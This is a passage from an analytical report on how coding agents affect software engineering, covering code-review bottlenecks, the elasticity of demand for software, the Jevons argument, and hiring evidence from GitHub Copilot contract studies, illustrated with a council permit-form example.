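Much of the extra code waited for a person to check it. In the paper's August version, average review time rose 49%, comments per pull request rose 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. For one junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed, only one senior colleague could approve changes to the project, and that colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

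Because pull requests did not get longer, Pipeline Mag infers that agents produce worse drafts and that adding reviewers addresses the wrong problem. But the same junior engineer said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, a new rule required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even if the drafts were as good as before.

The November figures give some support to a simpler explanation, that reviewers have more to read. Woodruff reports that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, if the figures measure hours. Active review of each pull request lasted 58.5% longer, but a review can last for days while the author and reviewer exchange messages, without either spending much more time on it.

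With the same two percentages, the net saving depends on how engineers had divided their time between coding and review. At a firm where they had spent 1.9 hours coding for every hour of review, the extra reviewing would cancel out the time saved on coding. If the ratio had been four to one, total time on the two tasks would fall by about 9%.

Adding reviewers can't easily clear the review queue, because they need to know the code. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the part that had changed. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it, but retracted this after seeing that reviews had become slower and more thorough. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

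*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

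The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality did not obviously fall. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss outages and slow damage to the code's structure, and merged pull requests don't show how much useful software the company produced. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and corporate maintenance involves a lot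 of old code.

He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a gain of about 1.5 times, and the rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026. Agents may not be the only cause of thinner human review, either. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 open-source developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents.

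Both responses to the queue appear common in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if people see review as a problem.

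### From commits to releases on GitHub

A different dataset also shows that AI tools increase the amount of code written more than the number of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from one year earlier. Together, autocomplete and two generations of agents raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (the packaged versions that users install) by 30%.

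They summarise the loss with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number describes how well more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review, and at very high values code could simply replace review. A standard production function shows what 0.25 implies. If code C and human effort H start at 1 and count equally, then

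output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. With human effort fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Unlimited code would also give 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but any weights produce a ceiling when the elasticity is below one.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team that releases every fortnight may put twice as much into each release without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that their data leave out internal and enterprise software, which includes most of the conventional software this report is about. Chen and Stratton's data are closer to that kind of software, and the gains of the engineers they studied shrank in much the same way.

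### Employment at firms that adopted agents

Chen and Stratton also looked for an effect on jobs and found none they could attribute to AI. Their two measures had very different margins of error.

The estimated effect of agents on the size of a firm's whole workforce, counted from LinkedIn profiles, was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimated effect on the number of engineers, counted as active workers on Jellyfish, was also statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

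For a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them engineers, the first result is consistent with an average loss of up to 29 jobs, and the second with a loss of up to 27 engineers. Such a firm could have cut 27 engineers and nobody else without contradicting either result. The precise zero is therefore weak evidence about engineers, who are a minority of the workforce at many firms.

The results are evidence against the idea that engineering jobs fall by half soon after a firm adopts agents. They are weaker evidence about slower changes. The August data stop in March 2026, when most firms had used agents for no more than about a year, so firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave would barely have started. The design also can't detect a change that hits every firm at once. If a firm without agents stopped hiring because it expected to buy them soon, the adopters would look better by comparison.

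### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think job losses on that scale will not come later either. They describe software work as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, which includes framing the problem, specifying and planning. The middle is execution, which covers design and implementation. The bottom is delivery, which covers testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining the result. Engineers move back and forth between these kinds of work rather than completing them in phases.

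On their account, agents have already compressed most of the middle layer, execution, so making it instant and perfect would change little. The other two layers require people who deeply understand the code, the business and its environment. Building that understanding takes time, even for someone who writes no code.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect deciding to remain a large part of the job however capable AI becomes. Once agents can make a certain decision, every competitor can delegate it to them, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and since software keeps getting more complex, they see no end to this. They expect delivery to remain because somebody must be accountable for what a team ships. AI is currently too unreliable for anyone to skip the checks, and if it becomes reliable, societies can still choose to hold people responsible through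 law, policy and professional norms. The engineer would become something like a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the 9% to 61% range for the share of engineering time spent writing code as evidence that writing code was never the bottleneck. That is fair for a firm at 9%, but at 61%, instant coding would let a firm produce the same software with well under half the engineering hours.

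Their argument about decisions applies better to companies that compete through software than to a council, because councils don't compete with each other over parking permits. If an agent can decide sensibly what happens when a connection drops during an upload, the council gains nothing from moving its engineer on to a subtler question about permits. It might have other work for the engineer, but that depends on how much more software it wants.

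### The UK Service Standard, point by point

Puntofisso, a technical assessor since 2020 who has assessed more than a dozen services, rated how much AI speeds up the work behind each of the Service Standard's 14 points. Of the first 12, only publishing the source code is rated "high impact". Several others also have a fast part and a slow part.

| Point | Rating | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
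|---|---|---|---|
| Understand users and their needs | Low | Summarising and tagging interview notes | Recruiting users and watching what they do |
| Make the service simple to use | Partial | Producing prototypes and simplifying text | Testing them with people |
| Create a secure service | Mixed | Scanning code, drafting lists of threats | Legal checks, data protection assessments, approval of risks |
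| Choose the right tools | Partial | Comparing options | Procurement timetables |
| Make new source code open | High | Documentation, scanning for exposed secrets | Licensing, and reviewing code that nobody understands |

An agent could produce ten versions of the permit form's proof-of-address page in a morning. Residents would still need to try each version, so the queue for user research might get longer, as Puntofisso warns. The rating for having a team with a mix of skills is "no, or possibly negative, impact", because an organisation that cuts researchers and designers loses the people who do the slow work.

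These ratings are one assessor's judgement. They don't include hours, and some points take longer than others. They also concern how quickly a public body can deliver a service, not how many engineers it needs. Researchers, not engineers, recruit the residents, while lawyers check the legal basis and buyers run the procurement.

Suppose the permit service takes 26 weeks to deliver, 18 for research and approvals and eight for engineering, and an agent cuts the eight weeks to two. Residents get the service only 23% sooner, but the council needs 75% less engineering time for it. Research and approvals can therefore keep a project slow without keeping engineers employed. The remaining work counts against premise 3 only if engineers do it, as they do most code review.

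### Agents that take on the other steps

The most serious objection to all this is that agents now do more than write code. On Alberta's PRISM project, a model drafted the requirements. Most firms in Chen and Stratton's data use AI review tools. The UK government reported that reviewing existing code was one of the two main sources of time savings in its trial of coding assistants.

Each step that an agent takes over adds to f in the formula. If writing code is 30% of the work, and agents become equally good at another 20% made up of debugging, tests and documentation, the ceiling rises from 1.43 to 2. If they also take on review and most of the requirements work, so that f reaches 0.9, the ceiling rises to 10.

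According to Public Digital's *How we built an AI colleague for the GovTech Barbados team*, the consultancy recruited local engineers for the Barbados government's digital team but struggled to find people skilled in design and user research. It therefore built Bimstack, an add-on for Claude that covers those roles along with product management, delivery management and software development. Bimstack turns a short brief into several prototypes, marks the assumptions in each, and uses transcripts of research with real users to produce the next version. It can also help a team assess its work against Barbados's 13 service standards.

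Bimstack also does what Public Digital calls synthetic research. It invents five or six likely users of a service, including people who are blind, have poor internet connections or read with difficulty. A separate agent then plays each of them, tries to use the service and reports where it got stuck. On the permit form, this might well reveal that an error message makes no sense when a screen reader reads it aloud.

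Puntofisso would object that nobody can generate primary evidence about people. A simulated tenant may point out that some residents have no bill in their own name, but it can't tell the council how many of its residents are in that position, or what documents they do have. Public Digital doesn't compare the problems that simulated users found with those that real users found, and it has a product to promote. The team also still feeds in interviews with real users. Bimstack is evidence that a government will hand some user research to an agent when it can't hire a researcher, but the quality of that research is unknown.

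Automating neighbouring steps together can save more than the formula suggests for each one alone. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can do by hand, do with AI help, or automate in unbroken runs called chains. A person might check the agent's work three times, after the plan, the code and the tests, but if the agent runs all three steps as a chain, one check at the end may be enough. On this theory, a small improvement in the weakest step can join two chains and produce a sudden jump in productivity, so the modest gains so far don't necessarily mean that later gains will be modest.

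Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November simulation, the growth of software output depends heavily on the pace of review. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

Nearly 80% of firms in the August data had used AI review tools, but the tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of all review comments, according to Pipeline Mag. The company that He and colleagues studied went from 19% to 84% automated coverage in about a year, so the low average may reflect caution or habit more than a limit of the tools.

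### Ability and accountability

Whether engineers keep the remaining work depends on why people do it now. People do some steps because agents aren't good enough at them, and better agents will take these over. They include finding faults in a long pull request and much of the debugging and testing in Narayanan and Kapoor's delivery layer.

Other steps stay with the engineer because the agent lacks the information they require. It can't notice a resident hesitating over a form in the town hall, and it doesn't know about a street's odd parking rule unless somebody has written it down. Recordings and better access to the council's records partly solve this problem, but a more intelligent model doesn't.

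A third group of tasks stays because an organisation or the law requires a person to answer for the result. Someone at the council has to accept the risk of storing scanned bank statements and explain the decision if the statements leak. According to InfoQ (2026), an engineer called Stern proposes a "grey box" approach to software work, in which people remain accountable for the specification and for verification. They don't read every line, as they would in a "white box" approach, or ship whatever the agent produces, as in a "black box" approach.

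Accountability requires a person to approve the code, but it doesn't determine how long the approval takes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment, each still under a person's name, roughly doubled. If agents become reliable enough to justify quick approval, a person will still be responsible, but most of the hours spent on review will disappear. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application already need very different amounts of review.

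The person who signs doesn't have to be an engineer, either. The permit manager can answer for the definition of a resident, and a data protection officer can answer for how long the council keeps the documents. But an engineer has to answer for whether the database keeps those documents private, at least until someone with other training can verify it. So the case against premise 3 is strongest for systems where a mistake could do serious harm and only an engineer can tell whether the agent made one.

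## How cheaper software changes the number of engineers needed

Premise 4 is that demand for software will not grow enough to absorb the time that agents save. That depends on buyers, so even a perfect benchmark score would not show whether it is true. The same productivity gain can shrink or enlarge an engineering team, depending on how much more software people want once it costs less.

### Three effects inside one organisation

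Suppose the council's four engineers put 12 forms online a year, and agents then double what each engineer can produce. Two engineers could deliver the same 12 forms. But each form also costs half as much, so the council may decide that more of its forty remaining paper forms are worth converting. If it orders 24 a year, it needs all four engineers again. Different people may also do some of the work. The permit manager might adjust a form's rules with an agent's help, or a senior engineer might take over jobs that used to go to a junior.

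*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) names the same three effects: productivity gains on existing tasks, changes in the scale of production, and changes in how firms allocate tasks across roles. Employment data show only the net result. In the paper's study of GitHub Copilot, firms hired fewer technical staff in the first year but kept the same technical headcount. Extra output may have nearly offset a large saving in labour, or both may have been small.

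### The simplest case

Assume that labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and buyers receive the whole saving. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If engineers become g times as productive, then:

- the price falls to 1/g of its old level;
- the amount bought rises by a factor of g^ε;
- each engineer produces g times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of g^ε / g = g^(ε−1).

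With g = 2 and ε = 0.5, buyers want 41% more software, and firms need 29% fewer engineers. If ε is 1.5 instead, buyers want 2.83 times as much software as before, and firms need 41% more engineers.

| Productivity gain (g) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 |

In this model, better agents make the change in headcount larger but don't affect its direction. So two people who agree about what agents can do may still disagree about whether headcount will rise or fall, if one thinks ε is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 1.5.

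The result also depends on how much of the saving suppliers pass on to customers. If productivity doubled and suppliers kept half of the saving as profit, the price would fall by only 25%. With ε = 1.5, the number of engineers would then fall by 23% instead of rising by 41%.

### When engineers are only part of the price

Buyers also pay for things like servers, sales staff, legal advice and user research. Let θ be the share of the price that pays for engineering. If engineers become 1% more productive, the price falls by about θ%, and the amount bought rises by about εθ%. The number of engineers needed therefore changes by about (εθ − 1)%, which is positive only if

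ε > 1/θ

If engineering makes up half the price, ε must be above 2 for headcount to grow. If it makes up a quarter, ε must be above 4.

This rule applies to small changes, and large ones are less favorable to employment. If the other costs per unit of software stay fixed, the price falls to 1 − θ + θ/g of its old level. The table shows the new number of engineers relative to the old number when engineering initially makes up half the price.

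| Productivity gain (g) | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Even with ε = 3, headcount rises at first and then falls. The price can never drop below half its original level, just as speeding up one part of a job can shorten the whole job only so much. The amount bought can therefore never rise more than eightfold, while the engineering needed for each unit keeps shrinking. Agents could create engineering jobs for several years and destroy them later, even if buyers' tastes don't change.

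### What agents cost to run

Agents also add expenses and work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost of subscriptions and tokens at $100 to $250 per developer per month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. Writing a specification for a medium-sized feature takes another 45 to 90 minutes, and senior developers have to check the output and fix its faults.

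Suppose an engineer costs $12,000 a month, and agents double the engineer's output for $2,000 a month. Work that used to cost $12,000 now costs $7,000, compared with $6,000 if the agents were free. If engineering is the only other cost and ε is 1.5, the number of engineers rises by 12%, compared with 41% if the agents were free. If ε is 0.5, it falls by 35% instead of 29%. In both cases, the charge for agents leads to fewer engineers than free agents would, because it raises the price of software without creating work for engineers.

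Heavy use of agents may cost more than it is worth if the gain is small. In the November version of their study, Chen and Stratton estimated that agents raised the number of finished issues by 13.7%. For an engineer who costs $12,000 a month, that gain is worth about $1,640 a month, which is less than the top of the cost range for heavy use.

Amazon warned its engineers about this kind of waste in October 2026. In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and engineer at the company, called counting tokens or lines of code a "deeply flawed" way to measure productivity. Terkowitz said that "tokenmaxxing is at odds with frugality" and told engineers to document cases where AI did not help. Employees had reportedly been running agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon closed in May. Another company,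 which Osmonbekov does not name, accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not limited employees' use.

Amazon still wants its engineers to use agents. Terkowitz considers usage figures informative if managers also check whether the heaviest users produce more. The price of a given result can fall quickly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, note that the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. A firm's total bill can still rise if its engineers give agents longer tasks.

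### Estimates of the elasticity

The available estimates of ε cover information technology as a whole or cloud computing, neither of which closely matches custom business software. Cette, Lopez and Noual (2004) studied hardware and software in France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. *ICT demand behaviour*, by Cette and Lopez, extended the work to eleven countries, and the working-paper version, Cette and Lopez (2009), gives figures for the start and end of the period. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects the estimates for cloud computing.

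| Market | Period | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software, five countries | 1975–2001 | Generally above 1 |
| Information technology, eleven countries | Early 1980s | About 2 or higher |
| Information technology, eleven countries | Mid-2000s | Close to 1 |
| Amazon's early public cloud | 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud computing, by type of virtual machine | More recent | 0.63–0.94 |
| Cloud computing, spot and on-demand | More recent | About 0.5 |

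The response to lower prices seems to weaken as a technology spreads. Cette and colleagues expected this, calling the high values typical of a diffusion stage and "necessarily temporary". The later estimates are around or below 1, which is too low for headcount to grow even if engineering made up the whole price. Taken at face value, they support premise 4. But the cloud data only covers firms that already have software to run. A small manufacturer that has never been able to afford a production-tracking system isn't in that data, and may respond much more strongly to a lower price.

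Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, is more optimistic, based on US software output. Real output has grown by about 9.3% a year, faster than output per developer, which grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developers has therefore risen. Bessen sees no reason why a further productivity gain of 50% should have a different effect.

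These figures allow a rough estimate of ε, if the 9.3% applies to the whole period from 2003 to 2025. Output per developer rose by 150% over those years, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell at the same rate and caused all the growth in output, ε was about 2.1. But the spread of smartphones and the web also made people want more software at any given price. If output would have grown by 4.5% a year even without a fall in price, ε was only about 1.1.

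Rising employment doesn't by itself show that cheaper software creates engineering jobs, because the jobs may have come from growth that would have happened anyway. A Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto, covered by The Decoder, estimates that the US has about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than it would have had without language models. If AI caused that gap, extra demand for software has not yet offset the labour saved, though many of the people who would have held those jobs probably work in related occupations.

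App store data are more direct evidence of demand since agents arrived. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iOS apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them.

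This is evidence against the idea that people will use any amount of extra software, but it has little bearing on the council's forms. People have limited spare time for consumer apps, whereas residents apply for a permit when they need one. An online form can also save caseworkers' time even if no more people apply.

### What happened after earlier falls in cost

Optimists often point out that software has become cheaper many times before and the number of engineers kept growing. Compilers are the closest precedent for agents. A compiler translates readable commands into a machine's own instructions, so a programmer can produce more in a day. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, US programmer employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions today, although the promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL hoped that ordinary users would write their own programs. Computers also became far cheaper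 and more useful over those decades, so compilers can't explain all of the growth.

Packaged software also saved labour, by letting one team's work serve thousands of customers. A restaurant that buys a packaged booking system uses a tiny fraction of the engineering that a custom system would need. The software industry grew anyway, presumably because most of those customers would never have paid for a custom system.

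Outsourcing is a weaker precedent because it made engineering hours cheaper without reducing the hours needed to write a program. If the lower price leads customers to buy any more software, the number of engineers worldwide must rise, even if the country that sends the work abroad loses jobs. Agents reduce the hours needed, so demand has to grow much more before employment rises.

Cloud computing mainly cut the cost of buying and maintaining servers, which is part of the price of software but separate from the cost of writing it. This increased demand for application developers while saving little of their labour. But Bessen counts the cloud among the tools that made developers more productive, so it may also have saved some labour.

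None of these episodes guarantees that demand will keep responding. In textiles, Bessen explains, falling prices raised both sales and employment for more than a century. By the middle of the twentieth century people's closets were full, and cheaper cloth no longer brought in many extra buyers. The council could go through the same sequence on a small scale. These numbers are invented:

| Engineering hours per form | Forms worth building | Total hours |
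|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 25 | 38 | 950 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |

The first halving of the cost creates work because many forms were too expensive before, but later savings reduce work because the council runs out of forms. An estimate of ε from the first halving would badly mislead anyone planning for the last one.

### The appeal to Jevons

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper power led people to use so many more engines that total consumption rose. Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, suggested early on that the same could happen with software engineers. If code became cheaper to write, demand for custom software might grow so much that employers needed more engineers.

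The arithmetic is the same as before, with coal in place of engineering hours and engine power in place of software. The analogy holds if buyers receive the savings, if they have enough unmet demand that ε exceeds 1/θ, and if additional software still needs engineers, as every additional steam engine needed coal.

Optimists mostly point to unmet demand. arachnemag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* argues that demand is much more elastic than people think, because we consume amounts of media and business services that would have astounded earlier generations. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for code is far from any ceiling. They contrast it with food, where mechanisation cut the number of farm workers because people can eat only so many calories, and note that a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. However, demand could be very large at a price of zero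 and still have a low elasticity at today's price, and the formula uses only the elasticity.

Fortune (2026) gives less encouraging precedents from office work. Cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew. Benedict Evans, cited in Schmidt's (2026) survey of the debate, argues instead that 150 years of office automation produced more clerks and accountants. Both can be right because Evans is counting different jobs from the tellers and bookkeepers in Fortune's examples.

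The same ambiguity affects software. Jayatillake's *Jevons Inversion* predicts that demand for software engineering will explode, but that people who don't regard themselves as engineers will do much of the work. Rutt's *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* says total employment may rise while some current developers lose their jobs, because employers will want different skills. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect amateurs to take over. They argue that the real barrier has always been the need for judgement and accountability, rather than the programming language.

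### Customers who build their own software

Malo and colleagues at the University of Utah examine whether customers will start making software they used to buy. They compare the costs of buying and building software over several years. The costs of buying are the price, integration, administration and the cost of being tied to a supplier. The costs of building are writing and checking the software, moving the data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures.

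An accountant who pays $200 a month for a client portal spends $7,200 over three years. Building one with an agent might take $3,000 of the accountant's time, $1,000 of checking and $1,800 of hosting and upkeep. That total of $5,800 is less than the subscription, but a 10% chance of a data leak that costs $50,000 raises the expected cost to $10,800, which makes buying cheaper. Even if the agent wrote the portal for free, buying would still be cheaper unless the other costs also fell.

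The paper has stronger evidence that customers can build more software than that they buy less. A search for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products found 575 projects, a third of them created since February 2025, though automated screening may have let through some poor matches. Separately, developers and agents produced 12 applications in 12 days to compete with products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. The suite had 2.6 million lines of code, but according to its own roadmaps, the typical application was only 50% ready for real work.

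The best evidence that coding agents have changed what organisations buy comes from a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A single small feature was enough to count, and the survey did not measure how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. In a separate Stack Overflow survey of people who build software in-house, 77.3% made small scripts and 63.0% made internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing paid suppliers.

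National accounts show no shift towards firms building their own software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the in-house share fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much for the same pay, the figure doesn't change, and if an accountant builds a portal without a developer, it may not be counted at all. Malo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the evidence on purchasing is mixed, so the data do not yet support the prediction in their title.

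Even if customers switch, the effect on engineers depends on what the new software replaces. The manufacturer's production tracker replaces a spreadsheet, so no supplier loses a sale. The tracker adds work for engineers if the manufacturer hires one to build and maintain it, but not if the production manager does both with an agent.

Replacing a purchased product is more complicated, because a supplier spreads its engineers' work across many customers. Suppose 20 engineers, each working 1,750 hours a year, maintain a product for 1,000 firms. That is 35 hours of engineering per customer a year. If every customer switched to its own version and each version needed 50 hours of engineering a year, total engineering work would rise by 43%, although the supplier's jobs would disappear. If each version needed ten hours, the total would fall by 71%.

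A software supplier that lost a few customers to cancellations would probably lose profit before it cut staff, because it needs almost as many engineers for 950 customers as for 1,000. US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, only 1.7% fewer than at the peak in November 2022. That figure includes sales and office staff, but it shows no sign that suppliers have yet cut many jobs because customers are writing their own software.

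### When the extra software needs no engineers

All the optimistic calculations above assume that each extra unit of software requires some human engineering. Bessen accepts that software employment could fall if producers no longer needed any human labour, but writes that for now people must still design new products and verify that the software matches the design. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise assume that agents are a poor substitute for engineers. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution supports that assumption for the tools in use up to early 2026.

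Cheaper software can reduce the number of engineers needed even if agents supply only part of it. In the simplest case, with g = 2 and ε = 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as much software and firms need 41% more engineers. If agents supply 29% of that software with no engineer involved, the number of engineers stays the same. If they supply half, it falls 29% below its original level. Greater demand then increases the use of agents rather than the number of engineers.

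*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers can take whole jobs. With an elasticity (ε) of 1.5, which would increase employment under the simple formula, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. The rise was only 0.7 points with ε = 4 and 0.3 points with ε = 8, because firms expanded enough to put AI workers in new positions instead of existing ones. But AI did only about a third of the work in each case, so the simulation is weak evidence about agents that could fill every new position. Elasticities of 4 and 8 are also far above any of the estimates for computing.

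Even if each program still needs a little human work, that may not save many jobs either. If a form takes one hour of engineering instead of 100, the council must order 100 times as many forms to keep its engineers as busy as before, but it has only forty left to convert.

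## What hiring and employment data show

Nobody has measured how much demand for custom business software rises when its price falls, so calculation alone can't show whether cheaper software means fewer engineers. Hiring and employment data show the net effect so far, but they also reflect other changes in the industry.

Hiring responds to a change in demand before headcount does. Suppose a firm has 800 engineers, and each year 200 leave and 200 join. If it cuts hiring by a quarter and 200 still leave, it will have 750 engineers a year later, a fall in headcount of about 6% without any layoffs.

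### A natural experiment with software contracts

The best evidence on how a coding tool affects hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that account for 38% of the US programming workforce. All of them already paid for GitHub's enterprise service, where companies store their code and review changes to it. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these customers an enterprise version of its coding assistant, Copilot. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

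Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers were larger, employed a higher share of technical staff and had been hiring faster before the launch. Raymond and Dillon made this comparison and found that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the eventual buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. AI therefore seems to destroy jobs or create them depending on which measure is used. Both results probably come from the boom of 2021. The buyers had hired unusually fast, so their hiring had further to fall, and they had kept the people they hired.

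Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates of firms' GitHub contract reviews. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers must approve a new programming tool, and they already deal with GitHub when its contract comes up for review. The firms had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an early chance to buy Copilot, while a firm with a review in November had to wait or start a separate approval process. Apart from that, the two firms should be similar. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, but adjusting for size barely changed the results.

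A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review. They also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month, a statistically significant difference.

The study's better-known figure is a 29% fall in quarterly hiring, from about 55 technical workers to 39. This is an estimate for firms that bought Copilot because of the review, which were only about a fifth of those reviewed. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect at those firms must have been about five times the average across all reviewed firms. Scaling up the estimate also scales up its uncertainty, and the 95% interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The study is therefore much better evidence that hiring fell than that it fell by 29%.

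Several checks support the idea that Copilot reduced hiring. Reviews before the launch had no effect on hiring, so a yearly budget cycle is an unlikely explanation. Hiring of accountants didn't fall, which counts against a general freeze on office jobs. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable rise in separations and could rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after the review, which is within the margin of error. These results are less reassuring than they sound, because most of the reviewed firms had not bought Copilot as a result of the review. Scaled up in the same way as the hiring figure, the 1.6% fall becomes about 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of more than 20% to a rise of about 10%. The hiring figures imply a similar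 fall, since the average firm had 823 technical workers and hiring 16 fewer every quarter would leave it 64 short after a year, or just under 8%.

### Fewer junior hires

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to analyze LinkedIn descriptions of technical jobs that began before Copilot's launch. They estimated how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, documenting, explaining and debugging code. The average was 47% for software engineers, 22% for quality assurance engineers and 7% for systems engineers. These are shares of listed responsibilities, which may differ from shares of working time.

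At firms that bought Copilot because of the review, hiring fell mainly among juniors in the jobs with the most coding. If Copilot had simply replaced coding, hiring of experienced people in those jobs should have fallen too. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't detectably change. Junior hiring in systems and infrastructure engineering didn't fall either. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates imply that Copilot cut this to 52%.

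The 40% figure is scaled up like the 29%, so its size is also uncertain. It is more certain that junior hiring fell further in roles with a lot of coding than in other technical roles, because the gap is clear even without scaling.

Firms hired fewer novices even though experiments have generally found that novices gain the most speed from AI. Raymond and Dillon suggest this is because a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job than a senior's. On the council's team, a senior engineer might have asked a junior to add a question to the permit form, explained what was needed and checked the result. With Copilot, the senior might find it quicker to add the question alone. The senior's coding is harder to hand over because it involves decisions such as how 25 forms should share a residence check.

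Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. After a review, the engineers they hired averaged 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while internal appointments didn't detectably change.

The firms also showed no clear shift in hiring to India, where about 58% of them had technical staff. Copilot might have made engineers there more attractive to hire by helping them understand unfamiliar code, or less attractive if they mostly did well-specified work that it could speed up. Hiring fell by an estimated 6% in India and 3% in firms' home countries. But the margin of error for India ranged from about a third lower to a third higher, so a sizeable shift in either direction is possible.

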